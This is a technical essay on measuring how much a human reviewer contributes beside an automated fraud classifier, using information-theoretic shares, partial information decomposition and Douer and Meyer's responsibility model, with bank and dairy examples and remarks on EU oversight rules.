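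### Does a share of evidence make sense?

Dividing one quantity by another makes sense only if equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale and its zero is not arbitrary. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, examines the first condition. He notes that probabilities are never exact, so someone who puts the chance of rain at 75% can't fault a colleague who puts it at 74%. If such small variations changed a measure of support greatly in one part of the scale and hardly at all in another, comparing differences between its values would be pointless. What counts as small must depend on the probability, since 0.05 is a minor change to 0.5 but an enormous one to 0.00001. Vassend makes it proportional to x(1 − x) for a probability x, and proves that the log likelihood ratio is then the only measure that is equally sensitive to small variations across the whole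 scale.

His proof rules out the competitors but, as he acknowledges, doesn't establish that the log likelihood ratio is itself such a scale. It also depends on accepting x(1 − x) as the size of a small variation. Still, the proof makes taking shares better justified for weight of evidence than for the Jensen-Shannon distance. Weight of evidence also has a natural zero, for evidence that is equally probable for frauds and honest payments. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies both weights by the same number, so the share stays at 59%.

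Weights add so simply only under conditional independence. Otherwise, as *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out, the second piece of evidence counts only for what it adds once the first is known:

weight(label and observation) = weight(label) + weight(observation, given the label)

If the classifier and the employee both respond to the size of the transfer, this sum counts the information they share under whichever comes first. To measure what the employee added to the classifier, an analyst should put the classifier's label first.

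One drawback of weight of evidence is that it compares only two hypotheses at a time. The Jensen-Shannon distance works for any number of states, so a bank that distinguishes fraud, customer error and honest payments can use Douer and Meyer's formula unchanged. To use Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' method, the bank would have to divide such a case into a series of two-way comparisons.

Ignoring the base rate can also be a weakness, because the effect of evidence on a decision depends on the prior probability. At a base rate of 0.2, her observation changes the right action from stopping the payment to letting it go, while removing the label would change nothing. At a base rate of 0.8, her observation lowers the probability from 98% to 58%, which is still above the 40% cut-off, so she should still stop the payment. Without the label, the probability would be 12% and she should let the payment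 through. Her share falls from 79% to 51% under one formula, which reflects some of this change, but stays at 59% under the other. Neither formula includes the payoffs, so neither can be relied on to identify which source changed the action.

Weight of evidence is therefore better for comparing the evidence of reviewers who work with different fraud rates. Douer and Meyer's share is better for explaining one decision to an inquiry, provided the three probabilities appear beside it, because it is closer to what the employee had reason to believe at the time. Both measures assume the decision happens at a single moment. Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* presents a model for decisions in which the relevant quantities change over time.

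### Whether the action was reasonable

Investigators will also want to know whether the employee acted sensibly on the information she had. Douer and Meyer treat this separately, by comparing the expected payoffs of the two actions at the combined probability of 8%. They use "accepting" a case to mean treating it as a signal, which here means stopping the payment.

Accept (stop the payment): 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

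Reject (let it through): 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

Letting the payment through is better by 16 points. A strict rule would call it right and stopping the payment wrong, but it would be equally strict if the difference were a hundredth of a point. To soften the rule, Douer and Meyer use the softmax function, which economists use to model choices between alternatives. It gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff. The reasonableness of an action is its softmax probability divided by that of the best action, which simplifies to

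reasonableness = exp(U_chosen − U_best)

where U is the expected payoff. The best action always scores 100%, so the employee's decision was fully reasonable even if the payment proves to be fraudulent. Stopping it would have scored exp(−16), about one ten-millionth.

The score separates the quality of a decision from its outcome, which is what an inquiry after a loss most needs. But the softening has little effect. In the example, the worse action scores above 50% only when the probability of fraud is between about 38.6% and 41.4%. Douer and Meyer note that almost all their results are close to 0 or 100%. In a rare exception they describe, with an observation of 0, a human d′ of 1.35 and a classifier d′ of 1.5, rejecting scores 78% although accepting is slightly better. Because the score can change sharply with a small change in the observation, it is hard to use when the observation is uncertain.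 If the employee's reconstructed observation changed from −0.5 to 0, the reasonableness of letting the payment through would fall from 100% to 7%.

The measure's steepness depends on the units of payoff. Suppose the points in the example are thousands of francs. Restating them in tens of thousands reduces the difference of 16 to 1.6, and the reasonableness of stopping the payment rises from practically zero to 20%. In hundreds of thousands it is 85%, although the decision and the better action are unchanged. The formula therefore needs a scale parameter that divides the difference in payoffs and changes along with the units. An analyst could estimate this parameter from how consistently people choose the better action when the difference is small. Without it, the difference itself is more informative. Stopping this payment would have lowered the expected payoff by 16 points.

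The result also depends on whose payoffs enter the formula. Douer and Meyer use the payoffs that the person attaches to each outcome, and observe that bank employees worry about their reputation and their supervisor's trust. If the employee lost 250 points for missing a fraud instead of 20, her cut-off would fall from 40% to about 7%, and stopping a payment with an 8% probability of fraud would become reasonable for her. The bank would still lose 16 points on average. An inquiry should therefore decide whether to judge her by the bank's payoffs or by the incentives that the bank gave her.

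## Calculating the information the human adds on average

The employee's 79% share belongs to a single payment. A manager deciding whether to keep human reviewers needs the incremental information, which is the average uncertainty that remains after the classifier's label minus the average that remains after the label and the employee's observation together:

I(state; e | label) = H(state | label) − H(state | label, e)

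In the example, the first term is 0.48 bits. The second is an average over everything she might observe. A single observation can raise her uncertainty, as an alert does, but the average can't exceed the first term.

To get the human's share, divide the incremental information by all the information that the two sources provide together:

share = I(state; e | label) / I(state; e, label)

### The chain rule

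The denominator is H(state) − H(state | label, e). Subtracting and adding H(state | label) splits it into two differences:

I(state; e, label) = [H(state) − H(state | label)] + [H(state | label) − H(state | label, e)]

The first bracket is the information from the label alone, and the second is the incremental information. This is the chain rule of mutual information:

I(state; e, label) = I(state; label) + I(state; e | label)

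The employee's observation could just as well come first and the label second. The total would be the same, but the two parts would differ.

### The calculation step by step

The inputs are the base rate, the classifier's hit and false-alarm rates, and the human's d′.

1. Update the base rate on each label. This gives a 72% probability of fraud after "signal" and 7.6% after "noise".
2. For each label, list the possible observations in small steps, for example from −5 to 6.5 in steps of 0.1. An observation e has the density qφ(e − 1.5) + (1 − q)φ(e), where q is the probability from step 1 and φ is the height of the standard bell curve.
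3. At each observation, use Bayes' rule to find the combined probability of fraud, and calculate its entropy. Multiply the entropy by the density and the step width, then add up the results. The sum is the average uncertainty left after she has looked.
4. Average over the two labels, weighted by how often the classifier gives each one.

Step 2 relies on conditional independence, because it uses the same two bell curves for her observations whichever label came first. The example gives these results:

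| Label | How often | Bits of uncertainty after the label | Bits after her observation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Signal" | 19.3% | 0.857 | 0.592 |
| "Noise" | 80.7% | 0.387 | 0.285 |
| Average | | 0.478 | 0.344 |

The employee therefore adds 0.478 − 0.344 = 0.134 bits per payment. The classifier alone provides 0.244 bits, so the two together provide 0.378 bits, about half of the 0.722 bits of uncertainty at the start. Her share is 0.134/0.378, or 35%.

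Running steps 2 and 3 once with the base rate of 0.2 gives the information from the employee alone, 0.216 bits. If the label came after she looked, it would add 0.378 − 0.216 = 0.162 bits, or 43% of the total.

The table also shows that her observation removes 0.27 bits on average after an alert and only 0.10 bits after "noise". But the classifier labels four times as many payments "noise" as "signal", so about three fifths of her incremental information comes from payments without an alert. If the bank showed her only the alerts, she would add 0.051 bits per payment instead of 0.134, and her share would fall to 17%.

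### Estimating the same quantity from records

An analyst with enough records doesn't need to assume bell curves. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of one agent's signal as the extra payoff an ideal decision-maker could get by using it in addition to another agent's decisions. The paper estimates this value by fitting two predictive models, one with the signal and one without, and comparing the payoffs of the best decisions under each. If the payoff is the logarithm (base 2) of the probability that the decision-maker gave to the true state, the expected gain equals the incremental information in bits.

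The bank's first model would predict fraud from the label alone, and its second from the label and the employee's confidence rating. For each payment, the bank would take the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the true state and subtract the first model's from the second's. The average of these differences estimates the employee's incremental information, even if her observations and the labels are correlated among frauds or among honest payments. Guo and colleagues advise cross-validating the models, because testing a model on the cases used to fit it will make her seem to add more information than she does. They also advise checking that the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

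The estimate can include only information the bank recorded. If the records contain the employee's unaided yes-or-no answers but no ratings, the same calculation recovers only about three fifths of the 0.134 bits.

### Why the information overlaps

The employee alone provides 0.216 bits and the classifier alone provides 0.244, which add up to 0.460. Together they provide only 0.378. The difference of 0.082 bits may seem odd, since the example assumes conditional independence and the two never look at the same feature of a payment.

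The information from the alert and from the employee's observation overlaps because both depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. An alert makes it more probable that the employee will find the payment suspicious, so that finding is partly predictable from the alert. If both observers were perfect, each alone would provide the full 0.722 bits, and the second to look would add nothing, even if they used very different methods.

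Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, give the identity behind this. The separate amounts exceed the joint amount by

I(label; e) − I(label; e | state)

Under conditional independence the second term is zero. What remains is the information that the label gives about her observation, 0.082 bits.

The overlap is an average, and for some labels the employee's observation removes more uncertainty than it would without the classifier. After an alert, it removes 0.27 bits, compared with 0.216 when she works alone, because an alert leaves more uncertainty for her to remove.

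### Ways to divide the overlap

The simplest option is to leave the 0.082 bits unassigned. The bank would then report that 35% of the information came from the human, 43% came from the classifier, and 22% could have come from either.

If the two shares must add up to 100%, one can average them over the two orders. The human provides 57% of the total if she comes first and 35% if she comes second, an average of 46%, which leaves 54% for the classifier. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It gives both orders equal weight, which is reasonable when dividing credit between two parties who worked as equals. It is less suitable for a bank that will run the classifier anyway and is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer too.

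Partial information decomposition is meant to determine what the overlap consists of. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information from two sources into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what only the combination provides (synergy). Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it, because a reader needs both to learn the message.

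The known quantities give three equations:

0.216 = redundancy + human only

0.244 = redundancy + classifier only

0.378 = redundancy + human only + classifier only + synergy

With four unknowns, the equations have no single solution. They determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, which is 0.082 bits, but neither quantity alone. "Either could have supplied it" therefore accurately describes those bits only if the synergy is zero. Otherwise, the redundancy is larger than 0.082 bits by the amount of the synergy. Similarly, the 0.134 bits of incremental information are the sum of "human only" and synergy.

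### Two proposals with very different answers

Williams and Beer get a fourth equation by defining redundancy directly. For each state, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources provide about it, then average over the states. In the example, the employee provides 0.790 bits about frauds and the classifier provides 0.854. They provide 0.073 and 0.092 bits about honest payments, respectively. The employee's figure is smaller both times, so the redundancy is 0.2 × 0.790 + 0.8 × 0.073 = 0.216 bits. This is all the information she has, so "human only" is zero.

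That result is hard to accept, since she has information about customers that the classifier lacks. The measure compares how much information each source provides, not whether the information is the same. Liardi and colleagues recount a similar, well-known objection in which two independent coins are tossed and the state is the pair of results. Each coin provides one bit about a different part of the state, yet the measure gives one bit of redundancy.

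Bertschinger and colleagues instead define unique information in terms of decisions. One source has unique information relative to another if there is some decision, with some set of payoffs, that a person could make better with the first source alone than with the second alone. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains this as a requirement that someone who claims to have unique information must be able to prove it.

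Both observers pass this test in the example. At the 40% cut-off for stopping a payment, the label alone leads to better decisions than the employee alone. Suppose instead that the decision is whether to call the police, which is worthwhile only if fraud is at least 80% likely. The label never raises the probability above 72%, so only a high enough observation by the employee can justify a call. The employee alone does better than the label alone whenever the cut-off is above about 68% or below about 13%.

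Bertschinger and colleagues measure the unique information as the smallest incremental information across all possible dependences between the two sources that leave the accuracy of each unchanged. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) provides an algorithm for finding this minimum. When there are only two states, one can also draw both observers' ROC curves, take the outer boundary that encloses them, and calculate the information of an observer whose ROC curve is that boundary. In the example, this observer has 0.272 bits of information, of which 0.244 are available from the label.

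The different rules give these results, in bits (rounding causes small differences in the totals):

| Rule | Human only | Classifier only | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no synergy | 0.134 | 0.162 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Williams and Beer | 0 | 0.028 | 0.216 | 0.134 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.189 | 0.106 |

The part credited to the human alone ranges from 0% to 35% of the total, although the bank, the employee and the classifier are the same in every row.

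### Why there is no agreed answer

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. None can satisfy every property that researchers consider desirable, because some of those properties contradict one another.

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that even three ordinary properties of information cannot all hold for the parts of a decomposition: no part is negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and the parts obey a chain rule for the state. Under the chain rule, if the state has two components, such as whether a payment is fraudulent and who sent it, the redundancy about both should equal the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known. Shannon's mutual information has all three properties, so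 any decomposition has to give up at least one property that holds for information as a whole.

If a bank distinguishes only fraud from honest payments, its state has one component, so the third property doesn't constrain the choice of measure. The bank then has only weak reasons to prefer one measure. The main assumption of Bertschinger and colleagues is that unique information depends only on how each source relates to the state, not on how the sources relate to each other. If we accept this and require the parts to be non-negative and to vary continuously with the probabilities, "human only" is at most 0.027 bits. But the assumption is a choice about what "unique" should mean, and the bank's data can't test it.

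The manager's question can be answered without settling any of this. If the employee leaves, the bank loses the information only she provides and any synergy, because synergy requires both sources. It keeps the redundancy, which the classifier still supplies. The loss is 0.134 bits under every rule in the table. The incremental share of 35% is therefore the best figure to report first, alongside the 0.216 bits she provides on her own. A decomposition is worth attempting only when someone also has to divide the credit.

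### A shortcut from squared sensitivities

If the classifier shows its full score instead of a label, the two sensitivities are enough for a quick estimate. The natural logarithm of an observer's likelihood ratio follows a bell curve with variance d′². Its mean is d′²/2 for frauds and −d′²/2 for honest payments. Under conditional independence the logarithms of the two observers add, and so do their means and variances. The sum has the same form as the logarithm for a single observer whose squared sensitivity is the sum of the two:

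d′²_joint = d′²_human + d′²_classifier

Douer and Meyer use this rule, which they credit to Pollack and Madans, as an upper limit on what a human and a classifier can achieve together. In the example, the squared sensitivities add up to 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so the joint d′ is at most 2.5. The human contributes 2.25 of the 6.25, or 36%.

The human's share of the average weight of evidence does not depend on the base rate, and there is no overlap between her contribution and the classifier's to divide. On frauds, her observation contributes 4.9 decibans on average and the classifier's score contributes 8.7. On honest payments, the averages are −4.9 and −8.7.

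When both observers are weak, squared sensitivity is also nearly proportional to bits. The information from one observer is then approximately

I ≈ p(1 − p)d′² / (2 ln 2)

with p as the base rate. If both sensitivities in the example were a quarter as large, the human's incremental share of the bits would be 35%, close to the shortcut's 36%. For stronger observers the formula gives too much, because the bits cannot exceed the initial uncertainty while d′² has no limit. At a d′ of 2.5 it gives 0.72 bits, practically all the uncertainty there is, when the correct figure is 0.447.

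With the actual sensitivities, the classifier's full score provides 0.336 bits and the employee adds 0.111, so her incremental share is 25%. The shortcut gives 36%, which overstates what the bank would lose without her but is close to the 37% average over the two orders. The shortcut should therefore serve as an estimate of a fair division of credit.

### What a yes-or-no label loses

The shortcut's 36% is close to the 35% calculated for the classifier with a label only because two errors nearly cancel in this example. The shortcut ignores the overlap, which makes the human's incremental share too high, and it assumes a full score, which makes her share too low.

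| | Label only | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.244 bits | 0.336 bits |
| Both together | 0.378 bits | 0.447 bits |
| Added by the human | 0.134 bits | 0.111 bits |
| Human's share, added last | 35% | 25% |
| Human's share, averaged over orders | 46% | 37% |

Reducing the score to a label discards 27% of the classifier's information. The employee makes up for part of this, so the pair loses only 15%. The pair's hit and false-alarm rates give an effective sensitivity (the d′ of a single observer who would perform as well) of about 2.26, below the 2.5 available with a full score.

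The human's share therefore depends partly on the display. The bank could raise it from 25% to 35% by hiding the score, even though the employee's judgment would be no better and the pair would know less about each payment on average. A regulator who required a minimum human share would reward the bank for doing this. When the share changes, an analyst should check whether the total in the denominator has changed too.

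### Carrying the sampling error through

The employee's d′ comes from a test with 100 frauds and 100 honest payments, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. Her share rises steadily with her d′, so the ends of one interval convert directly into the ends of the other:

1.1² / (1.1² + 4) = 23%

1.9² / (1.9² + 4) = 47%

The full calculation with a label gives a similar range. After a test of this size, the bank knows only that the employee supplies between 24% and 45% of the information, or between 0.077 and 0.196 bits per payment.

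For other values, the standard error of the shortcut's share s is approximately 2s(1 − s) × SE(d′)/d′. For the employee's d′, this gives 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.196/1.5, or 6 percentage points. For the classifier's d′ of 2.0, which has a standard error of 0.04, it gives less than one point. Testing the classifier on more old payments would therefore hardly narrow the range, while testing the employee on 400 payments of each kind would narrow it to between 30% and 42%.

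These ranges are too wide to rank individual reviewers. For example, a colleague with an estimated d′ of 1.2 would have a share of 26%, ten points lower than the employee's. If both took the same test, the difference of 0.3 between their sensitivities would have a standard error of about 0.27, so chance could easily explain it. The ranges also cover only the error from testing a limited number of cases. If the employee's observations were correlated with the labels, the whole range would shift, and a larger test would not reveal the shift.

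## Calculating how far the human determines the action

Incremental information describes the employee's evidence, whether or not she acts on it. To find out how far she determines what happens to the payments, an analyst has to look at her actions. The ResQu model of Douer and Meyer measures how well one could predict those actions from the automated side alone.

The model divides the joint work of a person and a machine into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Either party may do part of any stage. The human's responsibility is the proportion of the uncertainty about the final action that remains for someone who knows every variable on the automated side. When the machine only shows a label and the human has the last word, the definition reduces to

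action share = H(action | label) / H(action)

The share is 0 if the label always determines the action, and 1 if the action is unrelated to the label. It equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, an older measure of how well one variable predicts another.

### The table of labels and actions

The calculation needs the probability of each combination of label and action. For example, the employee stops a payment labelled "signal" in two kinds of case. Either the payment is a fraud that both she and the classifier catch (0.2 × 0.695 × 0.95 = 0.132), or it is an honest payment that both mistake for fraud (0.8 × 0.068 × 0.56 = 0.030). Together these make up 16.2% of all payments. The other cells follow in the same way from her two thresholds:

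| Label | She stops the payment | She lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Signal" | 0.162 | 0.031 | 0.193 |
| "Noise" | 0.028 | 0.779 | 0.807 |
| Total | 0.190 | 0.810 | 1 |

She stops 19% of payments, which gives H(action) = 0.701 bits. After an alert she stops 84%, leaving 0.635 bits of uncertainty about her action, and after "noise" she stops 3.4%, leaving 0.215 bits. The average, weighted by how often each label appears, is 0.296 bits. Her action share is 0.296/0.701, or 42%.

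She overrules the classifier in only 5.9% of cases, so the 42% doesn't measure how often she disagrees with it. Her decisions would be easy to predict if she always agreed, but a few disagreements add a good deal of uncertainty when most payments receive the same treatment anyway.

The numerator also equals the joint entropy of label and action minus the entropy of the label, H(action, label) − H(label). In their later paper on laboratory tests, Douer and Meyer mistakenly print this as H(action, label) − H(action). The mistake is easy to overlook because the wrong formula gives 43% in this example. The two formulas differ more when the human and the classifier answer "signal" at different rates.

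### How the share depends on the two sensitivities

Douer and Meyer's first proposition is that the share rises with the human's sensitivity and falls with the classifier's. Their second is that if the human and the classifier have the same payoffs, the share tends to 0 as the classifier's sensitivity becomes very large relative to the human's, and to 1 as it becomes very small.

The table below applies their formula with the example's base rate and payoffs. The last column is for a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

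| Classifier's d′ | Human's d′ = 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Perfect human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71% | 85% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 42% | 55% | 64% | 66% |
| 3.0 | 2% | 12% | 23% | 34% | 38% |

The argument for the first proposition has two halves. In the first, the human improves and the classifier stays the same. The probability of fraud after each label is then fixed, and so are the two likelihood ratios she needs, 0.26 and 8.14. Each threshold lies at (ln β)/d′ from the midpoint between her two curves, where β is the likelihood ratio. The thresholds are −0.89 and 1.40 at a d′ of 1.5, and −0.45 and 0.70 at a d′ of 3.0. As they get closer to each other, the label affects her action less, so knowing only the label leaves more of the uncertainty about her action.

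If the classifier improves instead, its labels become more reliable, so she lowers her threshold after "signal" and raises it after "noise", until she follows the label almost every time. H(action | label) approaches 0 while H(action) approaches the entropy of the base rate, 0.72 bits, so the ratio approaches 0.

The proof that the ratio rises as the human's sensitivity improves is incomplete. H(action) also changes with her sensitivity, and Douer and Meyer don't show that the ratio must still rise, although it does in the table.

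For the second proposition, Douer and Meyer use the upper limit on the pair's effective sensitivity, √(d′²_human + d′²_classifier). If one observer is far better than the other, this limit is barely above the better observer's own sensitivity, and the pair performs like that observer alone. If the classifier is far better, a rational human copies its label and her share is 0. If the human is far better, Douer and Meyer conclude that her actions are independent of the label, so her share is 1.

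That last step doesn't follow. A perfect reviewer working beside a classifier with a d′ of 2.0 doesn't need its labels, but the labels still predict her actions, because both depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. She stops every fraudulent payment and no others, so her share is H(state | label)/H(state) = 0.478/0.722, or 66%. It reaches 100% only if the classifier's sensitivity falls to zero. The problem doesn't show in the published graphs because no sensitivity in them exceeds 3.0. A classifier less than a third as sensitive as the human must then have a d′ below 1.0, so its labels predict the human's actions poorly.

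Within that range, Douer and Meyer report that the share drops below 20% once the classifier is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is very close to 0 once it is more than three times as sensitive. The ratio is less informative when it is near 1. For equal sensitivities, Douer and Meyer give a share of 40–60% if both are high and 60–80% if both are low, since a poor classifier adds little even for a poor reviewer. The 40–60% band is too narrow, because the share is 34% when the human and the classifier both have a d′ of 3.0.

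### When the classifier's designers have other payoffs

So far the classifier's threshold has suited the employee's payoffs. Douer and Meyer also consider cases where it doesn't, for instance because the designers think a miss is far worse than the employee does, or expect a different base rate. With a classifier three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share is under 10% when their thresholds are similar. It rises to 40–50% when one threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, is more than ten times the other. A rational employee therefore relies less on a more sensitive classifier if its designers assumed different payoffs or a different base rate. The effect is stronger when the classifier is only one and a half times as sensitive as the human and neither is very sensitive. When the human is three times as sensitive as the classifier, her share is very high whatever the thresholds.

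In the running example, suppose the bank's developers count a missed fraud as a loss of 290 points instead of 20. They will set the classifier's β at 4 × 20/300, or 0.27, a tenth of the employee's 2.67. Its d′ is still 2.0, but it now flags 95% of frauds and 37% of honest payments. A flagged payment has a 39% probability of being fraud, just under the 40% at which the employee should stop it. Almost any evidence of her own can now decide whether she stops it, and she stops 44% of flagged payments.

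Her action share rises from 42% to 66% because the alert has become less useful to her. The pair now catches slightly fewer frauds (73% instead of 74%) and stops more honest payments (8.2% instead of 5.3%).

### A coin toss scores 100%

For an employee who decides by tossing a coin, H(action) and H(action | label) are both 1 bit, so her action share is 100%, although she contributes no information about fraud. This is the main objection to the measure. It credits her with all the variation that the label fails to predict, wherever the variation comes from. (The misprinted formula would give her 71%, which is wrong even on the model's own terms.)

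Douer and Meyer avoid this result in their calculations by assuming a rational human who knows the classifier's error rates and maximises her expected payoff. If such a person had no evidence of her own, she would stop every payment labelled "signal", because 72% is above her cut-off, and let through all the others, so her share would be 0. They also assume that no noise arises within the combined system, so the same label and observation always lead the employee to the same action. She departs from the label only when her evidence is strong enough to change the best decision, so a positive share implies that she has added information.

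These assumptions exclude human inconsistency only from the theoretical share. Douer and Meyer note that the general model requires no particular view of human rationality, and in their 2023 paper they propose calculating the same ratio from records of past decisions. But real reviewers get tired and inconsistent. If the employee uses the right thresholds on nine payments out of ten and answers at random on the tenth, her measured share rises from 42% to 61%, even though her decisions get worse.

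An analyst who knows the true states can separate the two sources of variation with the chain rule:

H(action | label) = I(action; state | label) + H(action | label, state)

The first term on the right is the part of her independent variation that is related to the true state. The second is the variation among payments with the same label and the same true state. For the rational employee, the first term is 0.065 bits, about a fifth of the 0.296 bits in the numerator. It falls to 0.038 bits if she answers at random on one payment in ten, and it is zero for the coin-tosser. Reporting this term beside the share would show when a reviewer's independence is mostly noise.

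The second term is much larger than the first, even for the rational employee, because her own observations are imperfect. Nearly a third of her departures from the label are mistakes, in which she either releases a fraud that the classifier flagged or stops an honest payment that it passed. These mistakes count towards her share just as her successful corrections do.

### Does the share measure causal responsibility?

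Douer and Meyer call the ratio a measure of causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to outcomes. They distinguish this from role responsibility, the duties for which she is accountable. The two can differ when an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out, or when she has the authority but little reason to use it because the classifier is much better than she is.

An alternative, the counterfactual pivotality model, assigns an agent a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her action decisive. The employee's action is always decisive because nothing happens to a payment without it, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1 for every payment, however good the classifier is. Douer and Meyer reject this model for their purpose because it is deterministic and applies to one known set of actions, whereas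 a designer needs an average over uncertain future cases.

Their own measure has a different weakness as an account of causes. It measures prediction, and one thing can predict another without influencing it. The perfect reviewer, for example, would take the same actions with the screen switched off, so the label causes none of them. Yet when she works with a classifier that has a d′ of 3.0, her share is only 38%, and the formula attributes the other 62% to the classifier.

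To measure influence, an analyst would have to change the label while keeping the payment the same, for example by showing reviewers altered labels in a test. The perfect reviewer's actions would stay the same, while those of someone who copied the classifier would all change. The action share can't reliably distinguish these two people if the classifier is very accurate. Douer and Meyer describe their quantity as the human's "unique" contribution, and it is safer to read it that way, as the part of her actions that nobody could have predicted from the label.

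### A control room where the share was zero

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (2019), Douer, Redlich and Meyer applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor develops an electrical fault and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

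The operator has strong reason to trust the alert. Each container empties 4.8 times a day, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. The operator also has some independent knowledge of a container's state, because he connects the pipes when it is refilled. Operators estimated that they could judge the state correctly 90% of the time. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. Going to look costs 750 shekels, because the trip takes 15 minutes and delays production.

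Even if the operator believes the container still holds milk when he sees an alert, the probability that it is empty is 99.78%. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while going to look costs about 748, so he should press the button after every alert, whatever he remembers. Because the label determines the action, H(action | label) and his calculated share are both 0.

The researchers then described three incidents to five members of staff and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss. In the first, the operator flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, ruining 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator who took part in the study thought his fictional colleague bore little responsibility, because alerts are frequent and reliable. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible because he could have called to ask. The chief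 financial officer and the quality assurance manager gave similar ratings and also objected that he hadn't consulted anyone. So did the production line worker, whose colleagues have to clean up after such mistakes.

In the second incident, the container had been filled some hours before and 400 litres were lost. The supervisor and both managers now held the operator only partly responsible. In the third, he doubted an alert, went to check and found that it was correct. Most of the staff approved of the check, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the line worker still held him responsible for the delay. Across the incidents, he had little chance of avoiding blame.

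Douer and colleagues see a resemblance to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their situation. They also acknowledge that five respondents provide only anecdotal evidence. The first set of ratings may have another explanation. The managers complained that he failed to consult, which concerns his duties, so they may have been judging role responsibility, while the model calculated causal responsibility.

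Their complaint also has some merit even if we accept the model. The calculation includes only two actions, flushing the container or walking over to inspect it. It leaves out calling the supervisor, which would have cost much less than 750 shekels. In the calculation, the operator's memory is right 90% of the time, which multiplies the odds that the container is full by 9. To justify the walk, he would need evidence about 600 times more probable if the container is full than if it is empty. The supervisor may well have had evidence that strong, since he had filled the container half an hour before and a container usually lasts four hours. The calculated share of zero is correct for an operator who can use only his own memory.

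### Human oversight and the duty to check

Many policies respond to worries about automation by requiring a human in the loop, who must approve each action. Douer and Meyer call simple requirements of this kind potentially "misleading and futile". Their main application is an autonomous weapon that identifies targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. If the weapon's classifier is much better than the operator at identifying targets, a rational operator will approve nearly everything it proposes. In their model, the operator's share in determining the action is the same whether he must authorise each engagement or may only abort it, because he receives the same information and makes the same decisions. However, the model ignores time, and the two arrangements would be very different for an operator with two seconds to intervene.

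In an example that Douer and Meyer take from Horowitz and Scharre, an operator sits in a closed room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. He is formally in the loop, but he can't exercise meaningful control without any information of his own. Douer and Meyer expect a similar situation to arise under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, because institutions can comply by adding a person who relies almost entirely on the system. If a decision causes harm, that person may be blamed for it despite having had little ability to prevent it.

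This is a good argument against assuming that a person who signs off on a decision controls it, but it doesn't show that a person with a small share has no duty to check. Someone who approves every label without looking has a measured share of zero because she neglects her duty, and it would be odd if that neglect excused her. It is useful to compare the measured share with the calculated share. A bank employee who could have a share of 42% but has one of zero is discarding evidence. The dairy operator who always presses the button is making the best choice given his information, and any fault lies in how the factory arranged his work.

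A small action share can also be worth having, because the measure is an average and checks are often meant for rare events. The dairy has nearly 3,900 genuine alerts a month and one false alert. If operators could recognise half of the false alerts without delaying any genuine cleaning, they would overrule about one alert in 7,800. The factory would lose half as much milk, but the operators' action share would be about 0.1%, assuming the sensors reported "empty" and "not empty" equally often.

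This distinction matters for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, including by disregarding or overriding an output. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 14 sets no minimum action share, and a minimum would be a poor test of compliance because a provider could meet it by using a worse classifier or setting the threshold badly. A more informative test would be to give overseers cases that the system is known to get wrong and count how many they catch with the time and information they have at work.

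## Comparing the calculated share with what people do

The calculated action share of 42% assumes that the employee combines the label and her own evidence perfectly. The bank can calculate the same ratio from its records to find out what she actually does.

### Measuring the share from a log

The measured action share requires only two entries for each payment: the label the employee saw and the action she took. Suppose her log covers 10,000 payments:

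| Label | She stopped the payment | She let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Signal" | 1,267 | 667 | 1,934 |
| "Noise" | 521 | 7,545 | 8,066 |
| Total | 1,788 | 8,212 | 10,000 |

She stopped 65.5% of payments after an alert and 6.5% after "noise". The same calculation as before gives an uncertainty about her action of 0.677 bits without the label and 0.458 bits with it, so her measured share is 0.458/0.677, or 68%.

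With this many decisions, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 66% to 70%. The calculated share is much less certain, because her d′, estimated from the bank's test, could be anywhere between 1.1 and 1.9. But even a d′ of 2.0 would give a calculated share of only 55%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

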